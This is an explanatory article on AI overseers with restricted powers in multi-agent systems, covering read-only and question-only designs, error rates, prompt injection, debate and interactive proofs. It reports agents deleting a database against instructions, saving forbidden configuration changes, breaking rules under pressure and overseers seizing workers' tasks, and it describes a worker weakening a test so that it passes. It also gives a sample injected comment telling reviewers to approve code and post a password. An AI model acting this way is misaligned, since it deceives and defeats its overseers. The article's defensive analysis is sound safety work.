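# AI overseers with deliberately restricted powers in multi-agent systems

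## What a restricted overseer is and how it can be restricted

A restricted overseer is an AI agent that checks another AI agent's work and deliberately lacks some of the powers or information that agent has. For example, it may be able to read files but not change them, or it may only be able to ask questions. Companies that sell AI coding tools already use such overseers, and researchers have started to measure how many faults they catch.

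An agent here means a language model that acts through tools. A tool is a function that the surrounding program makes available to the model, such as opening a file or running a command. The model cannot run a tool itself, so it writes a request, and the program runs the tool and returns the result as text. The model then uses that result to write its next request, often for dozens of turns. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a design for one such program, separates the action that a model proposes from the action that the program authorises. The program can allow a proposal, refuse it, or refer it to a person first. Whoever writes the program can therefore restrict an agent by deciding which of its requests take effect.

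For larger tasks, designers often use several agents. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, divides the task among them and passes messages between them. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models delegate, describes the usual pattern, in which a main agent hands out sub-tasks and each sub-agent works on its own with a short list of permitted tools, then sends back a summary. In one of the test's set-ups, a planner and an explorer could only read, while a coder could also write. A worker is an agent that does the task and can change things. An overseer is an agent whose job is to check, question, advise, approve or block a worker.

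An overseer can examine the worker's trace, which is the record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. It can also examine the environment state, meaning the files, databases and settings as they stand after the worker has acted. The trace may not match the environment state. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent whose last message says a flight is booked, but the traveller has a seat only if the reservation exists in the database.

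### Four things a designer can limit

The most familiar limit is on what the overseer can do. A read-only overseer can inspect files, records or system state but cannot change them. It can still do most of its checking, because most checks don't change anything. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of agents that evaluate other systems' work, lists searches, database queries and running code among the ways a judge gathers evidence. It requires only that the results can alter the verdict.

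Designs differ on whether the overseer can run code. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a set of tasks for teams of agents, gave its overseer the full requirements, the worker's files and the worker's test logs, but no way to run commands, so it could not repeat a test. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar read-only mode, in which it can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* includes a sample code reviewer with tools only for reading and searching, but also a "research agent with restricted capabilities" that has no editing tools but keeps a command shell. Shell commands can also overwrite files, so an agent's tool list is a better guide to its powers than its description.

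Designers choose separately what the overseer can see, such as the worker's final message, the whole trace, or the environment itself. The overseer can see more than the worker does. In TeamBench, the overseer read the full requirements while the worker received a short brief. An overseer with no tools sees only the text it is given and can only write text back, so whoever assembles that text decides in advance what the overseer can find out.

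An overseer can also be restricted in what it says. Some overseers can give a verdict, some can advise, and a question-only overseer can only ask the worker questions. It cannot state a finding or propose a repair. The term "question-only" doesn't specify what the overseer sees, which could be every file in the project or a single sentence from the worker.

Finally, oversight may be binding, meaning the overseer can stop an action, or advisory, meaning it can only comment on one. In OpenAI's *Auto-review* and the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model decides in the user's place whether certain actions go ahead. This model doesn't need the power to edit anything, because the program waits for its decision.

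| Overseer | What the name limits | What the designer must still settle |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Action: it can change nothing | What it can read, what it may say, whether its word binds |
| Question-only | Speech: questions to the worker only | What it can see, and whether the worker must answer before going on |
| No-tool | Action and sight: text in, text out | Which text it receives, what it may say, whether its word binds |

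### Limits in software and limits in words

A designer who wants a read-only overseer can either remove its editing tools or leave them in place and write "do not edit any files" in the prompt that instructs the model. People call both results read-only agents, but only removing the tools makes edits through those tools impossible. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that the program enforces permission rules, while written instructions only shape what the model tries to do.

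Written limits sometimes fail. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live company database during a freeze on changes, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. This is a single incident, known largely from the user's own posts, and later experiments give a better idea of when written limits work.

Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, gave agents a tool for editing their own configuration, including six protected settings that limited what they could do. Some requests named a protected setting. Others described a goal for which changing a protected setting was the shortest route, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi. With no protection, their main model saved a forbidden change in 25 of 72 cases. Prohibiting these changes in the prompt worked only when the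 request was phrased in the same terms as the prohibition. When the prompt listed the six settings by name, the model saved a forbidden change in 0 of 36 cases where the request named a setting, but in 10 of 36 where it described a goal, compared with 8 of 36 goal requests with no prohibition. When the prompt instead described the forbidden effects without naming settings, the model saved a forbidden change in 0 of 36 cases for goal requests and 19 of 36 for requests that named a setting.

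The models attempted a forbidden change in 65 of 167 cases, and a check in code at the point where the tool saves the file blocked every attempt. If no model had attempted a forbidden change, the lack of saved ones would be poor evidence that the check works.

Agents also seem more likely to break written rules under pressure. *Concordat* (2026) tested customer-service agents that had a written rule to get an explicit yes before making a change. They followed the rule with cooperative customers. Under pressure, one model broke it in 29 of 128 runs, while a version whose software withheld the tools for making changes until the customer agreed made no unconfirmed changes. The effect of a written rule also varies by model. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) found that a written prohibition stopped two of three models from bypassing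 file protections, while the third continued to do so.

All of those agents were workers. The closest evidence on overseers comes from TeamBench, where Kim and colleagues ran the same teams in two ways, either assigning roles only through prompts or enforcing them with separate, sealed-off computing environments. Overseers made 256 attempts to edit the worker's code in the prompt-only teams and 72 in the enforced teams, where they had no permission to write to those files. The two kinds of team completed tasks at statistically indistinguishable rates, so someone who looked only at the finished work would not have noticed that some overseers had taken over the worker's job.

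Software enforcement covers only the routes the software checks. The check that Hossain and Mahmud tested sits inside one tool, so an agent with a command shell could rewrite the same file directly. Claude Code's rules for shell commands match the text of the command, so a rule against "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, misses the same operation written in a different form. For limits that must hold, Anthropic refers users to a sandbox, a technical boundary on which files, commands and networks an agent can reach, however it phrases the request. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces the boundary around Codex on a user's own machine, and a separate policy determines when the agent must stop and ask.

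### A payment test and four overseers

Suppose an online shop's payment code contains a bug. A customer with a 10 per cent discount on a $50 order pays $50 instead of $45. A test places this order, checks that the charge equals $45, and fails. The shop asks a worker to fix the failing test. The worker leaves the payment code alone and edits the test to check only that the charge is more than zero. It then runs the tests and reports "done, all tests pass", which is true, but the payment code still overcharges customers by $5.

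A question-only overseer that sees only the report and the worker's answers can ask what caused the failure and which files the worker changed. If the worker answers accurately that it relaxed the check in the test file, the answer reveals the fault, and giving it may prompt the worker to repair the code. If the worker instead replies that it corrected the discount calculation, the overseer can ask narrower questions but has nothing to compare the reply with. Even when the answers make the fault obvious, the overseer cannot write "reject this", so somebody else must read the exchange or the worker must act on it.

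What a no-tool overseer can find depends on what the orchestrator sends. It can conclude almost nothing from the report alone. With the full trace, it can see that the worker edited the test, did not edit the payment code, and then got a pass, which is enough for a firm objection. But *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' work by direct tests and file inspection, notes that a recorded trace may omit evidence about the final state, and that a checker with nothing else must rely on the agent's own record. For example, if the worker had run a script that resets every expected result to whatever the code currently produces and prints only "1 file updated", the trace would not contain the new text of the test.

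A read-only overseer can find the weakened check by comparing the test file with the earlier version in the project's history, whatever the report or the trace contains. It can also read the payment code and see that the discount never reaches the final charge. Without permission to run commands, it has to work this out from the code alone, and it cannot restore the old test to watch it fail or repair the bug.

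An unrestricted overseer can restore the old check, run it, find $50 where $45 should be, and correct the code. This probably gets the shop's payments working sooner, but no other agent has checked the overseer's change. The overseer is also a second agent that can do damage if it makes a mistake or falls for prompt injection, which is instructions that someone plants in material an agent reads.

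None of these discoveries by itself keeps the faulty change from reaching customers. An overseer with a binding verdict can hold up the release even if it has no tools, but if a read-only overseer's verdict is only advisory, the release can still go out after the overseer has described the bug exactly.

### Counting an overseer's errors

An overseer can err by letting bad work through or by objecting to good work. The miss rate is the share of harmful or faulty actions that it lets through, also known as the false-negative rate. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks or flags. Take 100 finished repairs, of which 20 are faulty:

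| | Overseer flags | Overseer approves |
|---|---|---|
| 20 faulty repairs | 12 | 8 |
| 80 sound repairs | 4 | 76 |

The miss rate is 8 out of 20, or 40 per cent, and the false-alarm rate is 4 out of 80, or 5 per cent. Neither rate is very informative alone, because an overseer can avoid all false alarms by approving everything, or all misses by flagging everything.

F1 combines two other shares into one score between 0 and 1. Recall is the share of faults that the overseer finds, here 12 out of 20, or 0.60. Precision is the share of its reported faults that are real, here 12 out of 16, or 0.75. The formula is

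F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

which gives 0.90 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.67. Approving everything scores 0, and flagging everything scores about 0.33.

F1 also depends on how common faults are, so comparing it across studies is risky. If the same overseer worked with a team that produces 20 faulty repairs in every 1,000, and its miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, it would still catch 12 faulty repairs but would now flag 49 sound ones as well. Precision would drop to about 0.20 and F1 to about 0.30, although the overseer would be no worse than before.

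In TeamBench, overseers approved 384 of the 778 submissions that an automatic grader failed, a miss rate of 49.4 per cent, and rejected 20 of the 305 that passed, a false-alarm rate of 6.6 per cent. Those counts give an F1 of about 0.66. The overseers were compact models from early 2026 or earlier, and their miss rates ranged from 36 to 77 per cent, so the average may be a poor guide to how a stronger model would perform. Another 942 runs ended without a valid verdict. When Kim and colleagues counted them all as rejections of failing work, the miss rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

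Measuring any such figure also requires an independent way to tell faulty work from sound work. In the payment example, a grader that ran the shop's own tests after the worker finished would record the repair as sound and count an overseer's objection as a false alarm.

### The kinds of evidence

Theorists work out what an overseer could learn in principle, for example from questions alone, under stated assumptions about the worker. They can show that an arrangement can work, or that no overseer of a certain kind could catch a certain fault. Researchers need experiments to find out whether current models meet those assumptions.

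Controlled experiments provide the best evidence of what a particular limit does, because researchers can change that limit while keeping the model and tasks the same. They often plant the faults themselves, so they know the right answers. However, the tasks are artificial, and newer models replace the tested ones within months.

Companies that deploy overseers can describe how the limits work in daily use, and some publish error rates from real traffic. But they choose what to publish, and real traffic isn't labelled in advance, so someone has to judge afterwards which actions were harmful. People who run teams of agents for their own work report costs and failures that no experimenter thought to test. They seldom repeat a job without the overseer, so their reports can show that a failure happens, but rarely how often it happens or what the overseer prevented.

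## Why take power away from an overseer

Most reasons for restricting an overseer are older than language models. Computer scientists in the 1970s worked out how much access to give a program, and accountants have long had rules about who may check whose work. Language models add another reason to restrict an overseer, because the text it reads can change how it behaves.

### Rules from computing and accounting

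*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for computers that several people share. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and every user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error, and if somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

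An overseer that reads a worker's code and reports on it doesn't need to edit that code, so under the principle of least privilege it shouldn't have editing tools. The principle applies less clearly to running tests, because an overseer may need to repeat a test to do its job, and least privilege doesn't justify removing access the job requires. One solution is to let the overseer run tests on a disposable copy of the project, so that its changes never reach the original.

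Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended separation of privilege, in which a lock needs two keys held by different people, so deceiving one of them is not enough to open it. Their examples were bank deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. In a team of agents, the worker can have the power to write a change and the overseer the power to release it. If the overseer can also edit, anyone who deceives it can get a change written and released without involving the worker. The protection is weaker if the same trick works on both agents, which is quite possible when they run on the same model and read the same files.

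Companies had their own version of this idea, called separation of duty, which David Clark and David Wilson brought into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). A company can split a purchase into placing the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. If a different person does each step, no clerk can pay for goods that never arrived without colluding with colleagues. Clark and Wilson also proposed that whoever certifies a procedure as sound should not be allowed to carry it out. For AI agents, this means an agent that approves changes shouldn't make them. Separation of duty is stricter here than least privilege, which would let an overseer make repairs if its job included repairing.

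Auditors have a similar rule about their own past work. The international ethics code for accountants describes a "self-review threat", the risk that auditors will not properly evaluate their own or their firm's earlier work. In most cases, US rules bar an audit firm from keeping the books of a company it audits. In the payment example, an overseer that corrected the discount code would then have to judge its own correction. Part of the auditors' reasoning may not apply to a model, which has no fees or reputation to protect. But an overseer that misunderstood how the discount works when it made the correction will probably still misunderstand it when reviewing the correction.

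### Prompt injection

A user may not notice a prompt injection, or planted instruction. Fortune gave the example of a web page with hidden text instructing an agent to share the user's emails.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which an attacker typed a command into a form and the program ran it instead of storing it as text. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, because it receives its instructions and the document it is reading as one stream of text, from which it predicts what comes next. For this reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as SQL injection, CyberScoop reported. The centre advised organisations to focus on limiting the damage, according to Security Boulevard's *Prompt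 Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025).

Filters that look for suspicious phrases are unlikely to be enough. OpenAI explains in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, like the plausible story a fraudster tells an employee. According to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), criminals are now developing tools for these attacks on AI agents.

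An overseer's job is to read what workers produce, so it can't avoid the risk by refusing to read untrusted text. Suppose the worker repairing the shop's payment code copies a sample from a public forum. A comment in the sample says that the security team has approved the file, and instructs reviewers to mark it as passed and post the shop's server password in the public bug report. The worker may ignore the comment but leave it in the finished code, which the overseer then reads. An attacker who already controls a worker could also have it write such a comment.

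*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier attacks in which injected text also took over the model that was supposed to detect it. The paper also describes "confused deputy" attacks, in which a program with few permissions gets a more powerful program to act for it. An overseer with more power than its workers is an obvious target for this attack. The paper's defence, which stopped every attack in its tests, gives each agent and tool fixed labels and enforces rules about which may call which, without asking a model to judge the text.

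### What an attacker gains

Saltzer and Schroeder divided security violations into releasing information, changing it, and preventing its proper use. An overseer can't post the shop's password if it can't send anything outside the system, and it can't alter the payment code if it has no write access. If the comment in the forum sample tricks an overseer with both restrictions, the attacker gets only the first half of the request, a false "passed".

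*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested the assumption behind this, that an agent tricked into reading something does no harm unless it then writes or sends something. Shavit used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks in which planted text tries to redirect the agent. He classed 44 of its 69 tools as reading the user's own data, 24 as writing or acting on the outside world, and one as fetching web pages. His system checked each of the agent's tool calls against a plan made before the agent had read anything untrusted. When he exempted the 44 reading tools from the check, attacks reached a harmful step no more often than before.

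Exempting the web tool weakened the protection, because an agent can put stolen data into the address of a page it requests, and whoever runs that site then receives the data. Shavit's agents were workers, and he replayed old records of a 2024 model instead of running new attacks, but even a read-only overseer could leak data this way if it can browse the web.

Restricting an overseer's powers does not protect its verdict. An attacker who controls a read-only overseer can make it approve a malicious change, which the worker or the release program then carries out with its own powers. If the verdict is binding, the attacker can also make the overseer reject good work, which is the third kind of violation.

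A designer can make the overseer's verdict harder to attack by limiting what the overseer reads. Shavit added a second model, a "guardian", to reconsider the calls the first check had flagged. The guardian saw the user's request, the plan and the list of calls, but never the tools' results, where planted text normally arrives. It released 22 to 25 per cent of the harmless calls that were still flagged and none of the more than 220 harmful ones. An attacker could still reach the guardian through text the agent had copied into a call, and Shavit did not test attacks written to fool it. An overseer that can't see the results also can't check whether the work is correct, so this restriction suits an overseer that checks permissions much better than one that looks for bugs.

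### When restriction pays

Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their principles as warnings to a designer and not as absolute rules. Restricting an overseer can make it miss more faults, and the designer has to compare that loss with the damage avoided. Restriction pays when

extra faults missed × harm per fault < number of reviews × chance of hijack per review × extra harm an armed overseer can do.

An overseer is hijacked when planted text gets it to follow an attacker's instructions, and it is armed if it can write or send. The right-hand side counts only extra harm because an attacker can get a false approval from an overseer whether or not it is armed.

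Suppose an overseer carries out 1,000 reviews. Restricting it causes one extra miss, which does 1 unit of harm. The chance of a hijack is 0.001 per review, and a hijacked overseer does 5 more units of harm if it is armed. The restriction costs 1 × 1 = 1 and saves 1,000 × 0.001 × 5 = 5, so it pays. The two sides are equal when the chance of a hijack is 1 ÷ (1,000 × 5) = 0.0002, or one review in 5,000. Changing the invented numbers can reverse the answer:

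| Extra misses in 1,000 reviews | Chance of hijack per review | Extra harm if armed | Cost | Saving | Does restriction pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 5 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 5 | 1 | 1 | Break-even |
| 10 | 0.001 | 5 | 10 | 5 | No |
| 10 | 0.001 | 50 | 10 | 50 | Yes |

A small drop in accuracy is enough to cause ten extra misses. If a fifth of the worker's repairs are faulty, 1,000 reviews include 200 faulty repairs, and the overseer misses ten more of them when its miss rate rises by five percentage points. Experiments have found that limits on inspection can reduce accuracy, so a designer can't assume that a restricted overseer will miss only a few more faults.

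It therefore helps to apply the inequality to one power at a time. Permission to edit the worker's files rarely helps an overseer find faults, so removing it takes almost nothing from the benefit on the left side and may greatly reduce the harm on the right. Permission to run the code can reveal faults that reading would miss, but it can also do damage. Whether to grant it depends on the size of each effect, and running the code in a disposable copy of the project may keep most of the benefit while removing most of the danger.

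The chance of a hijack is the hardest number to estimate. It is the share of reviews that contain planted text, multiplied by the share of those attempts that succeed. In the records that Shavit used, attacks succeeded in 300 of 629 runs, or 47.7 per cent. If one review in 500 contained such an attack, the chance per review would be about 0.001, as in the example. However, in Shavit's live pilot of a current agent, no attack succeeded, even without his defences. If newer models let only one attempt in 20 succeed, the same share of planted text would give a chance of 0.0001, and the restriction in the example would do more harm than good. But attackers adapt, and a trick that works once can work on every overseer running the same model, so a year without a hijack isn't strong evidence that the risk is low.

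An armed overseer can also do harm without an attacker, for example by meddling with the worker's code, as some overseers in TeamBench tried to do. A designer should add the expected damage from such mistakes to the right-hand side. The left-hand side should include the value of any repairs an armed overseer would have made correctly.

### Objections to restricting overseers

An overseer with no tools still has the power of its verdict. If its approval releases code to customers, that approval is probably what an attacker wants most, so the verdict should be limited too. A designer can make approval necessary but not sufficient, so that a change must also pass fixed checks in code and the worker must stay inside its sandbox. A hijacked overseer can then let through only what those other controls would have allowed. The designer can also follow Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe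 defaults and make refusal the default, so that an overseer that crashes or returns an unreadable answer approves nothing. People soon notice when work stops, but they may never notice a wrong approval.

Better judgement can't eliminate an overseer's mistakes. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a limit on guardrails, which are programs that decide whether another program may run. If "dangerous" depends on what a program does when it runs, no guardrail can block every dangerous program while allowing every safe one. It could catch every dangerous program by blocking everything. The proof covers all possible programs, so it doesn't show how often an overseer will err on ordinary work. But the result applies whether or not an overseer's powers are restricted, so more tools would not make its verdicts infallible.

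Another objection is that a read-only overseer may see secrets, such as passwords and customers' records, that the worker never needed. The remedy is confinement, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as letting a program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. Willison's (2026) blog advice for unattended coding agents includes running them in a sandbox, limiting outgoing network traffic, and keeping login keys and cloud credentials out of their reach.

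Even without network access, an overseer can leak a secret through what it writes. A verdict of "approve" or "reject" carries one bit of information, so it would take many reviews to pass on a password. A paragraph of advice or a question to the worker could contain the whole password, and a worker with network access could then send it out. Restricting an overseer to questions therefore does little to prevent leaks unless the program limits what the questions can contain.

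A restricted overseer may also be too slow, or others may ignore it. If it sees a worker deleting a database and can only write a comment, the data may be gone before anyone reads the comment. Binding oversight avoids this by making the action wait for the verdict. The delay can be short: Shavit's guardian took about 3.6 seconds per call and saw only calls that a much faster check had already flagged. A designer can also give the overseer a stop button, a much narrower power than editing. An attacker who gains control of the overseer can then halt the work but can't change it.

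Neither remedy helps much when harm is already under way and needs a quick repair, as when a faulty release is overcharging customers every minute. The harm from delay then belongs on the left-hand side of the inequality, and it may be large enough to justify an overseer with the power to act. A worker or orchestrator can also ignore an overseer that only advises, and people who run agent teams report that some limits are stated but not enforced.

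### Taking away goals as well as tools

All these limits leave the model itself unchanged. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed a more radical restriction. They worry that present training gives models goals that nobody chose, partly by teaching them to imitate people and partly by rewarding them for pleasing people. An overseer with such goals could pursue them through its answers alone, since people and programs act on those answers. The proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals and no means of acting, and would estimate how likely statements are to be true.

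A predictor used as a guardrail would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action breaks the rule under at least one of them. The surrounding program would block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. *AI Safety*, a 2026 proposal for combining several kinds of control, uses the example of an agent proposing to install a software patch. The paper also recommends adding other, partly independent checks so that safety doesn't depend on the predictor alone.

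The training is meant to keep the predictor from developing goals. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and nobody rewards it for what happens after people use its answers. The data also separates "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so that the predictor can learn from people's claims without assuming they are true.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned this into a mathematical argument. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would carry more than a set level of risk. Their central result is

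probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The paper defines R by grouping possible predictors by their training scores and taking the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, before training has favoured some predictors over others. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R should be tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. It does not measure either number in a trained system.

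The result also leaves out much of what an overseer of agents has to deal with, including prompt injection, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, and interactions between predictors. A Scientist AI with no goal of deceiving anyone might therefore still approve a harmful action because an attacker had misled it.

Critics doubt that the line between a predictor and an agent is as sharp as the proposal needs. A model that only rates chess moves can play chess if a program makes the move it rates highest. Bengio accepts that people can build agents this way. He told Wiblin in an April 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast that one can ask an honest predictor which action would probably achieve a goal, and he plans to build a safe agent on that basis. Defenders of the proposal reply that training matters more than use, because a model selected for accuracy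 is less likely to steer events than one selected for results. That seems a good reason to expect less danger from a predictor, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Some critics also argue that a very capable predictor could choose among several accounts of the world that fit the data equally well, and that nobody could tell whether it was using that choice to influence people.

Another criticism is that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to develop it, had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, while a version on the scale of the leading models would cost billions. Bengio and colleagues proposed adapting existing language models as guardrails in the meantime, but acknowledged that these would not be perfectly reliable. Such a guardrail would still be a model trained to imitate people, and they fear that such training can produce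 hidden goals.

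## Oversight by questions alone: theory and experiments

An overseer that can only ask questions, not open files, has to rely on a worker that may be mistaken or lying. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied a version of this problem in which a weak computer questions a powerful one whose answers may be false. They found that the weak computer can check a surprisingly wide range of claims by asking questions. But their proofs rest on conditions that teams of language models rarely meet, and experiments with language models have given much weaker results.

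### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier is an ordinary program that must finish in a reasonable time, but it can toss coins to choose its questions. A good protocol has two properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with high probability.
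- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with a small probability, whatever strategy it uses.

For an overseer, a failure of soundness is a miss and a failure of completeness is a false alarm. Soundness is stronger than a low miss rate in an experiment because it also covers strategies that nobody has tried.

The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. Four points joined in a row and four points joined as a star both form graphs with three lines, but these graphs are not isomorphic, because only the star has a point where three lines meet. Larger graphs can be much harder to compare. A graph with 50 points has about 3 × 10^64 possible relabellings, far too many to try one by one.

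Suppose the prover claims that graphs A and B are not isomorphic. The verifier has both graphs and repeats these steps:

1. It secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. It asks the prover which graph it started from.
4. It rejects the claim if the answer doesn't match the coin.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of A looks exactly like a shuffled copy of B, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. It passes one round with probability 1/2 and 20 rounds with probability 2^-20, or about one in a million.

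The verifier is convinced without learning how the graphs differ, because it already knows the right answer to each question and a prover can answer reliably only if the claim is true. The coin must stay secret, since a prover that could see it would pass every round.

### What one prover or two can establish

Adi Shamir's *IP = PSPACE* (1992) showed exactly which problems a verifier can settle by questioning one prover. They are the problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether a player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, the set of problems for which a verifier could check a short written proof.

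Shamir's proof turns such a problem into a claim about a very long sum, which the verifier checks with random questions. For example, let g(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y. Adding g over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1 gives 0 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 9, but a lying prover claims 10. The verifier asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a formula in x. The true formula is 7x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. To support the false claim, the prover must send a different formula whose values add up to 10, such as 8x + 1. The verifier then picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 and tests the formula there. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the verifier misses the lie for at most one of the 101 choices.

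Here the verifier can do the last test itself by calculating g twice. With 50 variables, the sum would have about 10^15 terms, but the verifier would need only 50 rounds, each removing one variable, and then a single calculation of g. Without knowing the right answers in advance, the verifier relies on each false answer committing the prover to another false claim, until the verifier reaches one it can check directly.

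László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund (1991) showed that a verifier can do even more with two provers that cannot communicate during the questioning, settling exactly the problems in NEXP, where a written proof may be exponentially long. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, but neither knows what the verifier has asked the other, so the verifier can ask them related questions and compare the answers, much as police question two suspects in separate rooms.

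### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a human judge, who could not have solved the problem, decides which is right. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that if the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the problem's size, the judge can again settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to design clever questions.

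Suppose a debater reports a wrong result for a calculation with a million steps. It also states the intermediate result at the halfway point, and its opponent chooses the half that contains the error. They divide that half in the same way. After 20 divisions, a single step remains, and the judge checks it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One debater writes a large code change and the other reviews it. The reviewer objects that a function returns the wrong value, the author traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one call to a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up. The debate has reduced a long review to one small check, but somebody still needs access to the system to make it.

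*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits of the debate the judge must inspect, and finds that very few are enough. The debaters, however, may have far more work to do. The original theory assumes that both have unlimited computing power. If they don't, a dishonest debater can use what researchers call an obfuscated argument.

For example, let x be the product of two very large primes. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals, and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor of x. Its opponent can run a quick test showing that x is not prime, so it knows that a claim about one of the intervals is false. But to say which one, it would have to find a factor, which is impractical for large enough numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments also arose in earlier experiments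 without anyone planning them.

Doubly-efficient debate, an earlier remedy, requires a debater to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. This lets an honest debater win with a reasonable amount of computation, but it gives up the advantage of examining only a small part of a long argument.

Prover-estimator debate is designed to keep that advantage. The prover divides its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator only estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The prover is rewarded only if it gets the direction right, and the reward is larger when the estimator's error is larger. The debate continues on the claim whose probability the prover disputed, until human judgement settles the last claim.

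This protects an estimator that can detect that there is a flaw but can't locate it. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is wrong by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, and the prover receives almost no reward.

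An honest prover, however, needs an argument that doesn't collapse when the probabilities are slightly off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if giving each smaller claim a chance ε of being wrong changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A proof that needs all 100 of its steps has ρ = 100, because an error in any one of them breaks it. For an argument with d levels of smaller claims, the main theorem gives

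honest prover's expected payoff ≥ 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1)

any prover's expected payoff ≤ (share of questions it answers correctly) ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η

when the estimator plays well. The estimator can make η smaller by doing more computation.

Training should therefore favour a prover that answers correctly, but the margin can be tiny. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the honest payoff is only guaranteed to reach 1/4,096. To be useful, η must be smaller than that, which makes 1/η² more than about 17 million. The theorem's upper bound on the estimator's work grows with 1/η², and also grows exponentially with the number of claims at each level. These are worst-case bounds, so an estimator might need much less work, but they don't show that the method is practical.

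The estimator can defeat a correct argument if the argument isn't stable. The protocol allows these false alarms to avoid misses. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since proposed another protocol that builds on this one.

A theorem about the best strategies doesn't show that training will find them. For this reason, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that research on supervising stronger systems should focus on learning.

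### Why the guarantees do not carry over to agents

In the payment example, a question-only overseer could ask what the repaired code charges for the discounted order. But the worker also knows that the answer should be $45, so it can say "$45" without having run the code, even if the code is broken. The graph question, by contrast, works because the right answer is impossible to find when the claim is false.

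Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, treat a language model's answer as evidence only if a false claim has a known minimum chance of failing the questioner's check, however the model replies. Clarifying questions may help the questioner decide what to check next, but the answers to them don't count as evidence.

Their example is a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If there are J requirements and at least one is broken, a check finds a problem with probability at least 1/J. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, here 1 − 1/J, and let c be the lowest chance that the organiser performs the check correctly. The chance that a false claim passes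 one check is then at most

1 − c(1 − q).

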